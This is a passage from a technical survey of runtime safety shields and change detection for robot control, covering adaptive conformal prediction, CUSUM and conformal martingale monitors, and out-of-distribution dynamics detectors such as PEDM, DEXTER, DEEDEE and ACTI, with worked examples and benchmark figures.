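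If the robot is far from any hazard, the shield does nothing. Otherwise it samples several actions from the agent, predicts the outcome of each and subtracts 2LΓ from the predicted safety margin. Γ is the adaptive radius, L is the most the margin can change per unit of prediction error, and the factor of 2 covers position errors for both the robot and the obstacle. The shield picks at random among the best actions that still have a positive margin. If no action has a positive margin, it takes the sampled action with the largest one. During the first 100 steps of each episode, the shield has no calibrated region because it is still collecting scores.

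Kwon and colleagues prove that the long-run rate of safety violations is at most δ + ε̄(1 − δ), where δ is the target miss rate and ε̄ accounts for steps on which the shield finds no safe action. With δ = 0.02 and ε̄ = 0.1, the bound is 11.8%. The bound is useful only if ε̄ is small, but the proof doesn't limit ε̄.

They tested the shield on two simulated robots, each with four tasks. In training, they multiplied gravity, friction and three other quantities by factors between 0.3 and 1.7. In the tests, the factors were outside that range, at 0.15 to 0.3 or 1.7 to 2.5, and there were more obstacles. The six competing algorithms received the true values of the hidden quantities, while the shielded agent had to infer them. The full method, which also penalises risky actions during training, consistently earned high reward with few violations. Two of the competitors violated the constraints about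 as rarely but earned less reward. They trained each method only three times. The shield's full check ran on 7% to 29% of steps, and episodes took 5% to 45% longer to compute.

If new weights describe the slippery floor well, they correct the mismatch in the shield's model and the prediction errors become small again. If no weights fit, the errors stay large and only the radius grows.

### Adapting a learned safety filter

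Huriot and colleagues use adaptive inference for systems that observe the world through camera images. A neural network assigns each action a safety value. A positive value means a learned backup policy should be able to avoid failure after the action. An ordinary filter lets the main controller act if the value is above a fixed threshold and otherwise switches to the backup. But the network may be inaccurate in situations rare in its training data, and a fixed threshold doesn't account for this.

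The ACoFi method checks each predicted value one step later by recomputing it from the new image. The score is how far the new value falls below the predicted one, or zero if the new value is higher, since only optimistic errors are dangerous. The filter raises the threshold for using the main controller by the adaptive radius. When α(t) gets so low that the radius is infinite, the filter switches to the backup policy whatever the predicted value.

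In one experiment, a simulated car had to reach a goal without hitting two obstacles. Training used constant speed and exact steering, and the tests added random changes of up to 100% to speed, steering or both. The table gives averages over 16 runs of about 600 steps, with α = 0.2 and λ = 0.05. A step counts as unsafe if its learned safety value is 0.1 or less.

| Random changes | Unsafe steps, fixed threshold | Unsafe steps, ACoFi | Backup steps, fixed threshold | Backup steps, ACoFi |
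|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1.2 | 0.0 | 10.2 | 22.3 |
| speed | 3.8 | 2.0 | 13.9 | 22.2 |
| steering | 4.8 | 1.7 | 18.4 | 25.7 |
| speed and steering | 3.4 | 2.4 | 18.2 | 25.7 |

The difference was larger on a harder driving task with movable obstacles. Over 1,000 steps, there were 140 unsafe steps with the fixed threshold, 54 with ACoFi at α = 0.5, and 20 with ACoFi at α = 0.1. Both filters also reduced the number of goals reached per run, from 5.9 without a filter to between 0.8 and 1.3.

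These numbers come from the same learned function that the filter is supposed to check. The later value is more accurate because it uses the new image, but it can still be wrong. If the network doesn't recognise a type of obstacle, it overestimates safety both before and after the step, and the score is zero. The monitor therefore detects inconsistency between successive values and can miss errors that affect both. Huriot and colleagues call their guarantee soft and assume that errors in the learned values coincide with real changes in safety.

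### Weighting misses by severity

The standard update treats a near miss and a serious accident alike. *Cost-Aware Adaptive Conformal Inference for Runtime Assurance in Dynamic Environments* (Wu, Ong and colleagues, 2026) replaces err(t) with err(t) × (1 + β × c), where c is the severity of the safety violation on a scale from 0 to 1 and β sets how much severity matters. Suppose β = 100 and a miss leads to a violation of severity 0.1. With the earlier values of α and λ, the miss lowers α(t) from 0.05 to −0.169 instead of 0.031. The controller then uses the largest possible radius for about 170 steps.

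Wu and colleagues prove that violations occur on at most a fraction α of steps in the long run and that their average severity over all steps is at most α/β. The controller takes only actions whose predicted safety margin is at least as large as the radius, so a violation, meaning a negative real margin, can occur only when the prediction error exceeds the radius. The proof assumes that such an action always exists, even when the radius is at its maximum. Wu and colleagues justify this with recovery manoeuvres such as emergency braking or hovering, but finding a manoeuvre that is safe under the worst possible prediction error is the hardest part of the problem.

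They compared the method with standard adaptive inference on four simulated control problems over 10,000 steps each. The controllers' goals deliberately conflicted with safety, and the dynamics changed during the runs. In one problem, a car on a hill, the target miss rate was 10%. Violations occurred on 6.0% of steps with the standard method and 1.5% with the new one. The new method also reduced the average severity from 0.0038 to 0.0008, just below the bound of 0.1/100 = 0.001, but the controller performed about 7% worse on its task. The figures for the car come from a single random seed, but over ten seeds the new method also had fewer and less severe violations on all four problems.

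The stronger response comes only after the system has left the safe set. This was acceptable in the tests because the controllers could steer the system back. For a robot on a ledge, the first severe violation is a fall, so the method couldn't help.

### When a growing radius works as an alarm

A fixed radius gives the clearest alarm. If the environment still matches the calibration data, about 5% of states fall outside the region. A monitor can bet on these misses as it bet on slips in the likelihood-ratio test. If a mismatch raises the miss rate to 25%, the monitor's wealth reaches 20 after about 13 steps. An unlucky calibration set can push the miss rate towards 10% without any mismatch, so the monitor should allow for that, increasing the delay to about 32 steps. Misses also cluster in closed-loop runs, and a cluster in a difficult but familiar area can still cause a false alarm.

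Adaptive inference removes this evidence because it adjusts the radius until the miss rate is back at 5%. Suppose a mismatch doubles the miss rate at every radius. α(t) then settles around 0.025 and the radius grows to about the 98th percentile of the scores, so the log of misses looks normal. The lower α(t) is still a sign of the mismatch, but it can disappear too. Wu and colleagues calculate the radius from the latest 200 scores. Two hundred steps after a lasting change, all of these scores come from the changed environment, so a target of 5% gives a miss rate of about 5% again and α(t) returns to about 0.05. The only remaining sign is that the radius in metres is larger than before.

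An infinite radius is the most obvious candidate for an alarm, and ACoFi already switches to the backup policy when it occurs. This alarm would react quickly to large errors, since three misses in a row trigger it in the example with λ = 0.02. But it has no known false-alarm level. Even if the model is right, misses are independent, and the 99 scores are representative, the radius becomes infinite about once in 600 steps. That is harmless for a filter that hands control back a few steps later, but far too frequent for an alarm that stops the robot or triggers a new calibration.

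It is better to base the limit on how much prediction error the shield can tolerate. If a robot has to pass between shelves with 0.3 metres of clearance on each side, the shield can safely absorb a mismatch that increases the radius from 0.1 to 0.15 metres. Above 0.3 metres, no action passes the check. In the shield from Kwon and colleagues, increasing the radius further does not change which action the shield chooses, because it subtracts the same amount from every action's margin. It keeps choosing the action that its unreliable model predicts to be safest. Operators should raise an alarm before the radius reaches that point, and keep the original radius so that the monitor can still count misses against it.

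Some mismatches don't push the prediction error outside the radius. In the earlier example of the car with worn brakes, the weaker braking changes the car's position by only 1 centimetre within a tenth of a second. If the radius for position is 2 centimetres, the mismatch causes no misses, yet the car stops far too late. The mismatch would add an error of 0.2 metres per second at each step to a score based on speed, and 17 metres to a score for the whole braking manoeuvre. The score therefore has to measure the error in the same quantity and over the same time span as the shield's safety calculation.

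On the ledge, a prediction region has two possible forms: it contains only "no slip", or it contains both outcomes. Suppose the builders log 99 dry steps with ten slips, and the model always predicts no slip. With α = 0.05, the region has to include both outcomes, so a slip never counts as a miss. With α = 0.15, the region contains only "no slip", so every slip is a miss. If the region stays fixed, testing whether misses exceed 15% is the same as the earlier test of the interval model, and the alarm takes about 42 steps on the wet ledge. With adaptive inference, the region on the wet ledge switches between the two forms and includes a slip about half the time. This keeps the miss rate at the intended 15%, although the robot slips on 30% of its steps.

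## Detecting a change after a long period of agreement

In the calculations so far, the ledge was wet from the monitor's first step. More often, a ledge stays dry for weeks and then gets wet. The betting monitor handles this badly because it loses wealth while the model is right. With a slip probability of p = 0.1, the bet on 0.3 loses 0.116 of log-wealth per step on average, so after 100 dry steps the wealth is near exp(−11.6), or about 0.00001. Once the ledge is wet, log-wealth grows by 0.154 per step on average. It must regain the lost 11.6 and gain another 3.0 to reach the alarm level, a wealth of 20. That takes about 95 steps instead of 20, and after 1,000 dry steps it takes about 780. The false-alarm bound still holds, but the monitor protects the robot less after a longer dry period.

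The monitor that averages over all possible slip probabilities does better, because gamblers who bet close to 0.1 lose almost nothing on a dry ledge. But it uses the whole history, and after a long dry period a few wet steps barely change the overall slip frequency. Its delay is about 30 steps if the ledge is wet from the start, 73 after 100 dry steps and 200 after 1,000.

### Restarting the bets

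The usual remedy is CUSUM (short for "cumulative sum"), which E. S. Page proposed in 1954. It multiplies a running score by the payoff e(xₙ) of each bet, but starts again from 1 whenever the score has dropped below 1:

C(n) = max(C(n − 1), 1) × e(xₙ).

The monitor raises an alarm when the score C(n) reaches a threshold c. On the ledge, a slip raises the score from 1 to 3, and five steps without a slip bring it below 1 again, so an isolated slip has no lasting effect. The score equals the wealth of the richest of many gamblers, each of whom started with 1 at a different step, so nobody has to specify when the ledge got wet.

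The Shiryaev-Roberts procedure adds up the wealth of all these gamblers instead of keeping only the largest:

R(n) = (R(n − 1) + 1) × e(xₙ), with R(0) = 0.

Both procedures store one number for each alternative they bet on. Both are e-detectors, which Jaehyeok Shin and colleagues introduced in 2024. *Optimal distribution-free sequential change detection with conformal martingales* (Bhattacharyya and Ramdas, 2026) defines an e-detector as a nonnegative score whose expected value, at whatever moment the monitor stops, is at most the expected number of steps up to then. The Shiryaev-Roberts score has this property because one unit of money enters at each step and fair bets never increase the expected total. The score is at least c at the alarm, so the expected number of steps before a false alarm is also at least c. CUSUM's score is never larger than the Shiryaev-Roberts score, so its alarm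 comes no earlier and the same bound applies.

With c = 10,000, the average time to a false alarm is at least 10,000 steps. The delay on the wet ledge is about ln(10,000)/0.154 ≈ 60 steps, however long the ledge was dry before. Raising c to one million makes the guaranteed average 100 times longer and adds only about 30 steps to the delay. Testing the interval from 0.05 to 0.15 gives payoffs of only 2 and 0.824, so the delay at c = 10,000 rises to about 128 steps.

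### What the new guarantee gives up

The average time to a false alarm is called the average run length. A lower limit on it is a weaker guarantee than a false-alarm level α. A monitor with α = 0.05 will probably never raise a false alarm, whereas one with a finite average run length is certain to raise one eventually. A high average also doesn't rule out early false alarms. A monitor that raises a false alarm at the first step half the time, and after 20,000 steps otherwise, has an average run length of about 10,000.

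If the environment model is correct, CUSUM and Shiryaev-Roberts with alarm threshold c have at most an m/c chance of a false alarm within m steps. With c = 10,000, the chance is at most 5% over 500 steps. If the robot's mission has a known length m, setting c = m/α keeps the chance of a false alarm during the mission to at most α.

The bound on the average is also cautious for CUSUM, because it also holds for Shiryaev-Roberts, which raises many more alarms. Vovk, Nouretdinov and Gammerman (2024), in *Validity and efficiency of the conformal CUSUM procedure*, suggest simulating the monitor to find a threshold that gives the desired frequency of false alarms. This is easy for a shield, because its model can generate the data.

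A monitor that has to run indefinitely with α = 0.05 can still restart its bets if it rations the money. The builders divide an initial wealth of 1 among gamblers who start at different steps, and gambler k holds a share w(k) in cash until step k. Holding cash is a fair bet, so an alarm at 1/α remains valid. Bhattacharyya and Ramdas use the shares

w(k) = 1/ln(e + k − 1) − 1/ln(e + k),

which add up to 1 and shrink only slightly faster than 1/k. Here e is Euler's number. The gambler who starts at step 101 has a share of 0.00045 and must multiply it by about 44,000 to raise the alarm alone. The monitor pays for the stronger guarantee with a delay that grows with the logarithm of the time before the change.

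The table gives approximate delays on the ledge, calculated from the average growth rates. The first three monitors have α = 0.05. All of them except the one that averages over alternatives are given the wet ledge's slip probability of 0.3.

| Dry steps before the change | One bet from the start | Average over alternatives | Rationed restarts | CUSUM, c = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 30 | 29 | 60 |
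| 100 | 95 | 73 | 70 | 60 |
| 1,000 | 780 | 200 | 90 | 60 |
| 10,000 | 7,600 | 620 | 108 | 60 |

In the last row, CUSUM may well have raised a false alarm before the ledge got wet. One false alarm every 10,000 steps is tolerable if an alarm only makes the robot stop and test the floor. If an alarm shuts down a factory, the rationed version is worth its extra 48 steps.

### Conformal p-values over a stream

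These bets need a probability for every transition. When a predictor gives only a next state, a monitor can bet on conformal p-values instead. It computes an error score for each step and compares the newest score with all the scores so far:

p(n) = (number of larger scores + u × number of equal scores, including the newest) / n,

where u is a random number between 0 and 1 that breaks ties. If the newest of 100 errors is the third largest, its p-value lies between 0.02 and 0.03. As long as the scores are exchangeable, the p-values are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, whatever the distribution of the errors.

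A bet on the next p-value is therefore fair if its payoff averages 1 over the interval from 0 to 1. The wealth from a sequence of such bets is a conformal test martingale, and conformal CUSUM is the CUSUM procedure applied to it. On the ledge, the score is 1 for a slip and 0 otherwise. The natural bet has a payoff of 3 if the p-value is at most 0.1 and 0.778 if it is larger. When slips make up a tenth of a long record, every slip has a p-value of at most 0.1, so the payoffs match the likelihood ratio even though the monitor was not given p = 0.1.

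Vovk and colleagues prove that when the observations are independent and share one distribution, the average time between alarms is at least c, and in the long run alarms occur on at most 1/c of steps. They also construct a bet for any assumed pair of distributions before and after a change. As long as nothing changes, the bet's wealth behaves exactly as the likelihood ratio would if the assumed first distribution were correct. Engineers can therefore use a threshold from ordinary CUSUM theory without knowing the distribution of their data.

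Conformal monitors have a weaker guarantee of fast detection. In one simulation, 1,000 tosses of a fair coin were followed by 1,000 tosses of a coin with a 60% chance of heads. The conformal wealth rose after the change and then levelled off, while the likelihood ratio kept growing. Vovk and colleagues call this decay. It happens because the monitor ranks each new observation against a record that includes observations made since the change, so the changed environment gradually comes to look normal.

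Decay can prevent detection on the ledge. Suppose the ledge gets wet after 100 dry steps. As slips accumulate in the record, many of them have p-values above 0.1 and reduce the wealth. On average, the wealth grows for only 44 wet steps, by a factor of 12. To reach c = 10,000 at the average rate, the monitor needs about 375 dry steps before the ledge gets wet. After 1,000 dry steps, decay matters less and the delay is about 72 steps, compared with 60 for the monitor that knows the model.

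### Optimal detection and its negative examples

Bhattacharyya and Ramdas show that the older conformal methods can be far slower than necessary. Their first example is a conformal test martingale without restarts, whose bet exactly matches the distribution after the change. If the change comes after n observations with no earlier alarm, the detection delay is almost certain to exceed 9% of n when n is large. This lower limit would hold even if every later p-value gave the maximum increase in wealth. In the example, wealth shrinks before the change about as fast as it grows afterwards, so the typical delay is at least as long as the period before the change.

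The second example concerns conformal CUSUM and Shiryaev-Roberts. The theoretically ideal delay is proportional to ln c, but here the delay is at least proportional to √c. At c = 10,000, ln c is 9.2 and √c is 100, before any constants. The example is limited evidence against these methods because its monitor uses an unsuitable bet. The bet multiplies wealth by a larger factor when p-values are high, whereas the change makes middling p-values more common. Log-wealth falls by 0.045 per step before the change and still falls by about 0.036 afterwards, so the monitor has no upward trend to detect.

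Betting on several alternatives at once isn't sufficient either. For example, one gambler might bet on high p-values, which is correct after the change, while another bets more cautiously on low ones. Both lose money before the change, but the first loses it faster, so by the time of the change the second holds almost all the remaining wealth. Conformal CUSUM, as Vovk and colleagues define it, divides the group's current wealth by its earlier wealth. This cancels the group's total losses but doesn't correct the uneven split between the gamblers.

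The solution is to restart the whole group with its original split at every step. In practice, a monitor with several alternatives should run a separate recursion for each one and average the scores, including for the three gamblers on the ledge who bet on 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5.

Bhattacharyya and Ramdas also learn which errors a change makes more common. They divide the stream into short blocks, draw a histogram of the p-values in the previous block and reorder the ranks in the current block so that recently common values rank highest. The bets then only have to favour high ranks. The histogram has to use past p-values because a score based on the raw data could be 1 for any observation that hasn't occurred before and 0 for the rest. That score would always rank the newest measurement highest and produce false evidence of a change.

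This method provably detects a change after a delay of about (ln T)/KL for a fixed false-alarm level, or (ln c)/KL for a fixed average run length c, where T is the number of observations before the change and KL is the divergence between the new and old distributions. No valid method can do better to first order, even one that knows both distributions. These results hold asymptotically, as T grows. If T stays fixed, no method that works for every distribution is guaranteed to detect every change, because the data look like a stream from the new distribution with a few odd observations at the start.

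Their simulations show the same limit. The data were normally distributed with a mean that jumped from 0 to 1.2, with 50 streams for each change time and α = 0.05. When the change came after 2,000 observations, the restarted method detected it in every stream, with a median delay of 34.5 steps, while the version without restarts detected it in none within 10,000 steps. When the change came after 250 observations, the restarted method detected it in only 28% of streams within 1,250 steps. The comparison exaggerates the value of restarting, because both versions used an aggressive bet that loses about 1.05 of log-wealth per step before the change, nine times as much as the bet on the ledge. The simulations also used a fixed score, so they don't test the learned one.

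### Why controlled systems are different

Successive states of a controlled system depend on each other, so they are rarely exchangeable, and conformal p-values computed from them are usually invalid. A change in the agent's own behaviour can also cause a false alarm. If the drone starts flying a new route, the distribution of its positions changes even though the wind and the motors are the same.

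Scoring the model's residuals, the differences between predicted and actual next states, can remove much of this dependence. Suppose the next position is a known function of the state and action plus independent random noise with the same distribution everywhere. If the model's function is right, the residual is just the noise, so the scores are exchangeable whichever route the agent picks. The assumption of identical noise fails if the noise depends on the state. If prediction errors are typically 2 centimetres over open ground and 6 centimetres between buildings, a new route between buildings looks like a change in the environment. Dividing each residual by the spread the model expects at that location fixes this, provided the expected spreads are right. A model that is slightly wrong near one building still produces a run of similar errors there, so the p-values are no longer independent.

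A conformal stream also tests whether the errors have stayed the same, while the shield relies on them staying within the range its model allows. If the ledge is wet from the first step, the conformal monitor has no change to detect. If the slip probability drifts from 0.06 to 0.14, the monitor may raise an alarm even though both values lie inside the interval.

If the stream starts with the builders' original log, the move from the log to the real ledge counts as a change. But the log has only about 150 steps, after which the average growth on the wet ledge stops at a factor of about 40, enough for a threshold of 20 but far short of 10,000. The monitor can also rank every new error against the log alone. Hennhöfer, Kirsch and Preisach (2026), in *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python*, note that each p-value is then valid on its own but all of them share the same calibration data. A log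 with unusually small or large errors therefore shifts them all in the same direction, and multiplying bets on them no longer gives an exact false-alarm bound.

When a shield has transition probabilities, betting against its interval model is the better choice, because the bets don't require exchangeable data and they test the probability range directly.

### Acting to learn about a change

An agent that suspects a change can also choose actions that reveal it. Banerjee, Liu and How (2016), in *Quickest Change Detection Approach to Optimal Control in Markov Decision Processes*, study an MDP whose transition probabilities switch once from one known model to another. Their detectors multiply the ratios of the two models' transition probabilities, like the bet on the ledge. If the designer can state a probability ρ that the change happens at any given step, the detector uses Shiryaev's version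 of the recursion:

S(n) = (S(n − 1) + 1)/(1 − ρ) × ratio.

With ρ = 0, this is the Shiryaev-Roberts procedure. For CUSUM, the detection delay is about the logarithm of the threshold divided by the average log-likelihood ratio per step after the change. That average depends on the agent's policy, and the policy that earns the most reward under the old model may produce hardly any evidence against that model.

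One example is a shop that orders stock while demand switches from a low average to a uniform distribution with much higher values. The shopkeeper sees only what is left on the shelf. If the shop stocks three items, a demand for three and a demand for fifteen both leave the shelf empty, so stocking more reveals more about demand. With room for 20 items, the best ordering policy for the old demand produces 2.56 units of log-evidence per step, while the most informative policy produces 8.45. But the informative policy wastes money on storage if demand hasn't changed.

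Banerjee and colleagues therefore use two thresholds. Below the lower one, the shop follows the best policy for the old model. Between the two, it follows the most informative policy, and above the upper one it switches to the best policy for the new model. When each lost sale cost 100, the total cost was 4,057 for a shop that knew when demand changed, 4,980 with a single threshold and 4,579 with two. In six versions of the problem, the second threshold removed between 29% and 43% of the excess over the cost for a shop that knew when demand changed. Banerjee and colleagues chose the thresholds that minimised the cost in each version, so a shop that had to guess them would save less.

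In *Controlling a Markov Decision Process with an Abrupt Change*, Dahlin, Bose and Veeravalli (2022) study when a controller should switch policies if it doesn't choose actions to gather evidence. The controller tracks the probability that the change has already happened. On the ledge with ρ = 0.01, three slips in a row raise this probability from 0 to 29%. Using an approximate cost that assumes the system settles quickly after each switch, Dahlin et al. prove that the best rule is to switch when the probability reaches a threshold. The threshold depends on how costly an early switch is compared with a late one, and on the current state, partly because waiting is more worthwhile when the next transition will be informative. In a simulated MDP with five states, the rule's cost was at most 0.7% higher than that of a controller that could see the change. In the shop problem, it was at most about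 3.4% higher.

Both methods assume that the designer knows the new model in advance. If the designer doesn't, Banerjee and colleagues suggest testing all models that differ from the old one by at least a minimum amount and adopting the one that fits best when the alarm sounds, but they don't evaluate this approach.

Neither method has a safety constraint. Walking on the ledge is the most direct way to find out whether it is wet, so a robot that only sought evidence would do so as soon as it had some evidence of a change. A shield can use the lower threshold to keep the robot off the ledge and send it to a floor of the same material, where a slip does no harm. With CUSUM and a lower threshold of 100, this happens after about 30 wet steps instead of 60. False alarms are more common at that threshold, but each one only sends the robot on a short walk.

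## Detecting unfamiliar dynamics when the model is a neural network

Shields that work from camera images or continuous measurements often rely on a neural network's predictions, so a monitor has no table of transition probabilities to check. Some of these networks output a probability distribution, which a monitor could test by betting against it, but the distribution is learned from limited data and its accuracy in any particular state is unknown. Most researchers therefore score how surprising each step is and raise an alarm when the score is high. They call this out-of-distribution (OOD) detection because it looks for transitions that differ from those in the training data.

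### Detection by prediction failure

*Out-of-Distribution Dynamics Detection* (Danesh and Fern, 2021) describes the basic method, which is to train a forward model, a network that predicts future observations, on runs in the normal environment. At runtime, the monitor uses this model to predict the observation a fixed number of steps ahead. The anomaly score is the distance between the predicted and actual observations.

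The number of steps matters because small errors grow. In the earlier example of worn brakes, the car's position is off by only 1 centimetre after a tenth of a second, but the error grows with the square of the time, so a prediction one second ahead is off by a metre. However, the alarm can't come until that second has passed. Danesh and Fern compared predictions 1, 10 and 20 steps ahead and found similar results on average, but the longer predictions worked better when a sensor's error grew slowly.

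Danesh and Fern's benchmark has seven simulated tasks, including balancing a pole, landing a spacecraft and walking on several legs. Each test run starts normally and switches at a random moment to one of eight altered versions. Four of these corrupt the sensors, for example by fixing a reading at zero, and four change the physics through wind, gravity or the agent's parts. They left out changes that made the agent crash almost immediately, because a crash is easy to detect and the goal is to raise the alarm before one happens.

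They measured detection delay, the false-alarm rate and the area under the curve (AUC). The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen anomalous step scores higher than a randomly chosen normal one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. Their best method did better than guessing, but they saw much room for improvement. Later papers mostly report the AUC, which makes detectors easy to compare because it doesn't depend on a threshold. For the same reason, an operator can't use it to work out how often the alarm will go off.

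### Noise in the world and ignorance in the model

A large prediction error can have a harmless cause. A drone in gusty air often lands 20 centimetres from the predicted point, however good its model is. This randomness in the world is called aleatoric uncertainty, and more data does not reduce it. Epistemic uncertainty comes from what the model has not learned, and it is high where the model had little training data.

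An ensemble of probabilistic networks can separate the two. The builders train several networks, each on a different resample of the data, and each network outputs a mean and a variance for the next state. The total variance is then

average of the networks' variances + variance of the networks' means.

In gusty air that the drone has often flown through, five networks might all predict a spread of 10 centimetres around nearly the same point, so the first term is large and the second small. Over a lake that the drone has never crossed, each network might predict a spread of only 2 centimetres, but around points 30 centimetres apart, which makes the second term much larger than the first. The second term is called ensemble disagreement and is a common OOD score.

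A shield can calculate how much the networks disagree about an action before the agent takes it, which is an advantage over prediction error, available only afterwards. But because the calculation doesn't use the outcome, disagreement can't respond directly to a change in the dynamics. In the example of the car with worn brakes, five networks trained with good brakes all predict that full braking will cut the speed by about 0.75 metres per second in the next tenth of a second, but the real drop is 0.4. The networks still agree because the speed and the action are familiar, so only the prediction error of 0.35 shows that something is wrong.

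PEDM (short for "probabilistic ensemble dynamics model"), which Tom Haider and colleagues proposed in 2023, uses an ensemble but scores the outcome. Each network draws several possible next states from its distribution, and the score is the smallest squared distance between any of these samples and the real next state:

score = minimum over all samples of ‖real next state − sampled next state‖².

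Taking the minimum makes the score tolerant of noise, because at least one sample will usually land near any plausible outcome, but it discards information about how often each outcome occurs. On the ledge, 40 samples from a network that has learned the dry slip probability of 0.1 include at least one slip 98.5% of the time. The score is then zero whether the robot slips or not, so PEDM would miss the change on the wet ledge, as the check for impossible transitions does. Danesh and Fern average the distance over all samples instead. If a wrong prediction of slip or no slip counts as a distance of 1, their score averages 0.18 on the dry ledge and 0.34 on the wet one. However, averaging raises the score wherever the environment is noisy, even where the model is correct.

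### Anomalies that last for many steps

By 2024, PEDM was the strongest published detector. In *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection for Reinforcement Learning*, Nasvytis, Sandbrink and colleagues (2024) criticized both the design of such detectors and the way researchers tested them. The tests mostly added fresh random noise at every step, whereas a smudge on a camera lens causes the same error in a whole series of images. A detector based on prediction error may barely respond to this kind of repeated error. Many detectors also judged each step by its score alone, ignoring the evidence from earlier steps.

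The new tests used noise that depends on its previous value, with fresh randomness added at each step. In the illustration, each value keeps 95% of the previous one. The resulting offset is typically about three times as large as its change from one step to the next. When a model predicts the next reading from the current one, its prediction error reflects mainly that change, so most of the offset stays hidden.

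Accumulating scores matters most when an anomaly raises each one only slightly. If the anomaly raises the mean score by half a standard deviation, the AUC for single steps is only 0.64. Averaging scores over 20 steps raises the AUC to 0.94 if the steps are independent, but the gain is smaller if they are correlated.

DEXTER, a detector proposed by Nasvytis and colleagues, has no forward model. It slides a window over each measured quantity, calculates hundreds of statistics such as peaks and correlations over time, and passes them to an algorithm that recognises unusual combinations. A second version, DEXTER+C, adds up the anomaly scores with CUSUM.

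In *DEEDEE*, Aljaafari, Torr and colleagues (2025) reduced the statistics to two, the average of the last ten values and a measure of how closely the latest value resembles the others in the window. They report about 600 times less computation and an average gain of 5 percentage points in accuracy. The factor of 600 matches the difference in training time between DEEDEE, at about 2 seconds, and DEXTER, at 20 minutes. PEDM took 4 minutes to train, roughly 110 times as long as DEEDEE.

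DEEDEE's 5-point gain is its average AUC advantage over DEXTER when correlated noise corrupted the sensors. With this noise in the pole-balancing task, PEDM scored 0.51 to 0.62, DEXTER 0.81 to 0.93 and DEEDEE 0.84 to 0.96. When the correlated noise disturbed the state itself, DEEDEE led DEXTER by about 9 points. But in 20 tests with altered actions, body masses or forces, DEEDEE averaged about 3 points below DEXTER. PEDM did far better than both on four of the five severe changes to a simulated reaching arm, with an AUC of 0.95 or more, while DEEDEE scored between 0.65 and 0.72. Aljaafari and colleagues write that DEEDEE beat PEDM in all 12 tests with correlated sensor noise, but their table shows PEDM ahead in one, by 0.87 to 0.82.

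These results favour simple statistics for detecting faulty sensors and a forward model for detecting many changes in the dynamics. Changes in the dynamics are the usual threat to a shield. DEEDEE also ignores the agent's actions, so it can mistake a new route for a change in the environment.

### Scores that rise without any anomaly

Many of these tests compare scores within a single run, treating steps before the change as normal and later steps as anomalous. This assumes that scores would stay level without the change. A landing spacecraft is harder to predict near the ground than high up, so its prediction error tends to rise during every run. If the error in a normal run rises steadily from 1 to 2, every late step scores higher than every early one. Labeling the last two thirds of that run "anomalous" then gives an AUC of 1, even though the dynamics never changed.

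*OOD-RL-Bench* (Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew, 2026) removes this effect by pairing each anomalous run with a clean run that has the same random seed. It compares their scores at the same step, so a rise that occurs in both runs cancels out. One detector, which measures how quickly similar trajectories move apart, had looked strong in the comparison within runs, but its AUC fell to 0.54 with paired runs.

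The pairing is imperfect when a change affects the agent's movement, because the two runs then diverge. A detector then gets credit for recognising the consequences of the fault as well as the fault itself, but a shield that relies on detecting the consequences may act too late.

The same researchers used paired runs on a larger scale in *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning* (Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew, 2026). They compared 15 detectors in six simulated environments, with ten separately trained agents in each. They also labelled the later part of clean runs as anomalous. Eight detectors, including PEDM and their own new detector, ACTI, distinguished the later part from the earlier part, even though neither contained an anomaly.

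ACTI trains one network to predict the next state from the current one and another to predict the current state from the next. For each observed transition, it takes the difference between the two networks' log-likelihoods. It then subtracts the value typical of clean runs at the same step, divides the absolute value of the result by the usual spread, and averages this over the last 20 steps. Comparing the two directions was meant to cancel out the difficulty of transitions that are hard to predict either way.

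ACTI had the highest average AUC, 0.958, against 0.917 for PEDM, and needed less than a hundredth of PEDM's computing time per step. Mittag and colleagues also tested a version with only the forward network and the same averaging and correction. Its AUC was statistically indistinguishable from ACTI's and its alarms came about two steps earlier, so the backward prediction did not improve detection. They recommend this forward-only version. Averaging over 20 steps raised the AUC by 0.040, correcting for the usual rise by 0.009, and including the agent's actions by 0.010. In an earlier trial with one agent and no paired runs, the benefit of including actions had looked nine times as large.

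| Detector | AUC, average of four anomalies in six environments | AUC, spacecraft moves more than expected | AUC, same fault growing slowly | Average delay in steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ensemble disagreement | 0.864 | 0.536 | 0.526 | 27.1 |
| error of one forward network | 0.911 | 0.686 | 0.633 | 11.8 |
| DEXTER | 0.905 | 0.737 | 0.679 | 46.4 |
| PEDM | 0.917 | 0.790 | 0.729 | 12.5 |
| ACTI | 0.958 | 0.805 | 0.724 | 11.1 |

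The two spacecraft columns are more relevant to shields than the overall average. Three of the four anomalies behind the average only altered the recorded observations, and the fourth was a stuck actuator. Mittag and colleagues left the other five anomalies out of the main comparison because they could not set comparable strengths in every environment. When the fault changed how the spacecraft moved, every detector did worse, and ensemble disagreement was hardly better than guessing.

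Including actions may help more in practice. These agents nearly always chose the same action in the same state, so knowing the action added little to knowing the state. An agent that is still learning, or that a shield often overrides, is less predictable. Correcting for the usual score at each step only works if runs start alike and follow a similar course, so it would not suit a delivery robot that works all day, whose situation at step 300 can differ from run to run.

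### From a score to an alarm with a known error rate

A high AUC doesn't bound the number of false alarms. Mittag and colleagues set most thresholds at the 95th percentile of scores from clean runs, so each of those detectors raises an alarm on about 5% of clean steps, or about 25 times in a clean 500-step run. Random alarms at that rate would come about 20 steps after any given moment on average, so the delays of 11 to 13 steps in the table are only about 7 to 9 steps shorter than chance.

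In OOD-RL-Bench, PEDM used a stricter threshold, the highest score in a set of clean validation data. This still gives no useful bound on false alarms over a long run. If all scores are exchangeable, a new clean run as long as the validation data has a 50% chance of exceeding the threshold.

A stricter threshold delays detection. For example, suppose a detector has an AUC of 0.95 and its scores are independent and normally distributed. If it raises false alarms on 5% of clean steps, it catches three quarters of anomalous steps, so the average delay is between one and two steps. To keep the chance of a false alarm within 500 steps below 5%, the false alarm rate per step must drop to about 0.01%. The detector then catches only 8% of anomalous steps and takes about 12 steps on average to raise an alarm.

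Conformal calibration can bound the false-alarm rate for a whole run, much as it gave a region for a whole path, if the builders record the highest score in each of n clean runs. With 20 runs, using the largest of these scores as the threshold gives a false-alarm rate of at most 1/21, or 4.8%. Mittag and colleagues already collect 20 runs for calibration, so this would need no extra data. But the bound covers only one future run. Over m future runs, the chance of at least one false alarm can be as high as m/(n + m), so keeping it to 5% takes 190 clean runs for ten future runs and 19,000 for a thousand. The bound also assumes that the agent and the shield don't change after calibration.

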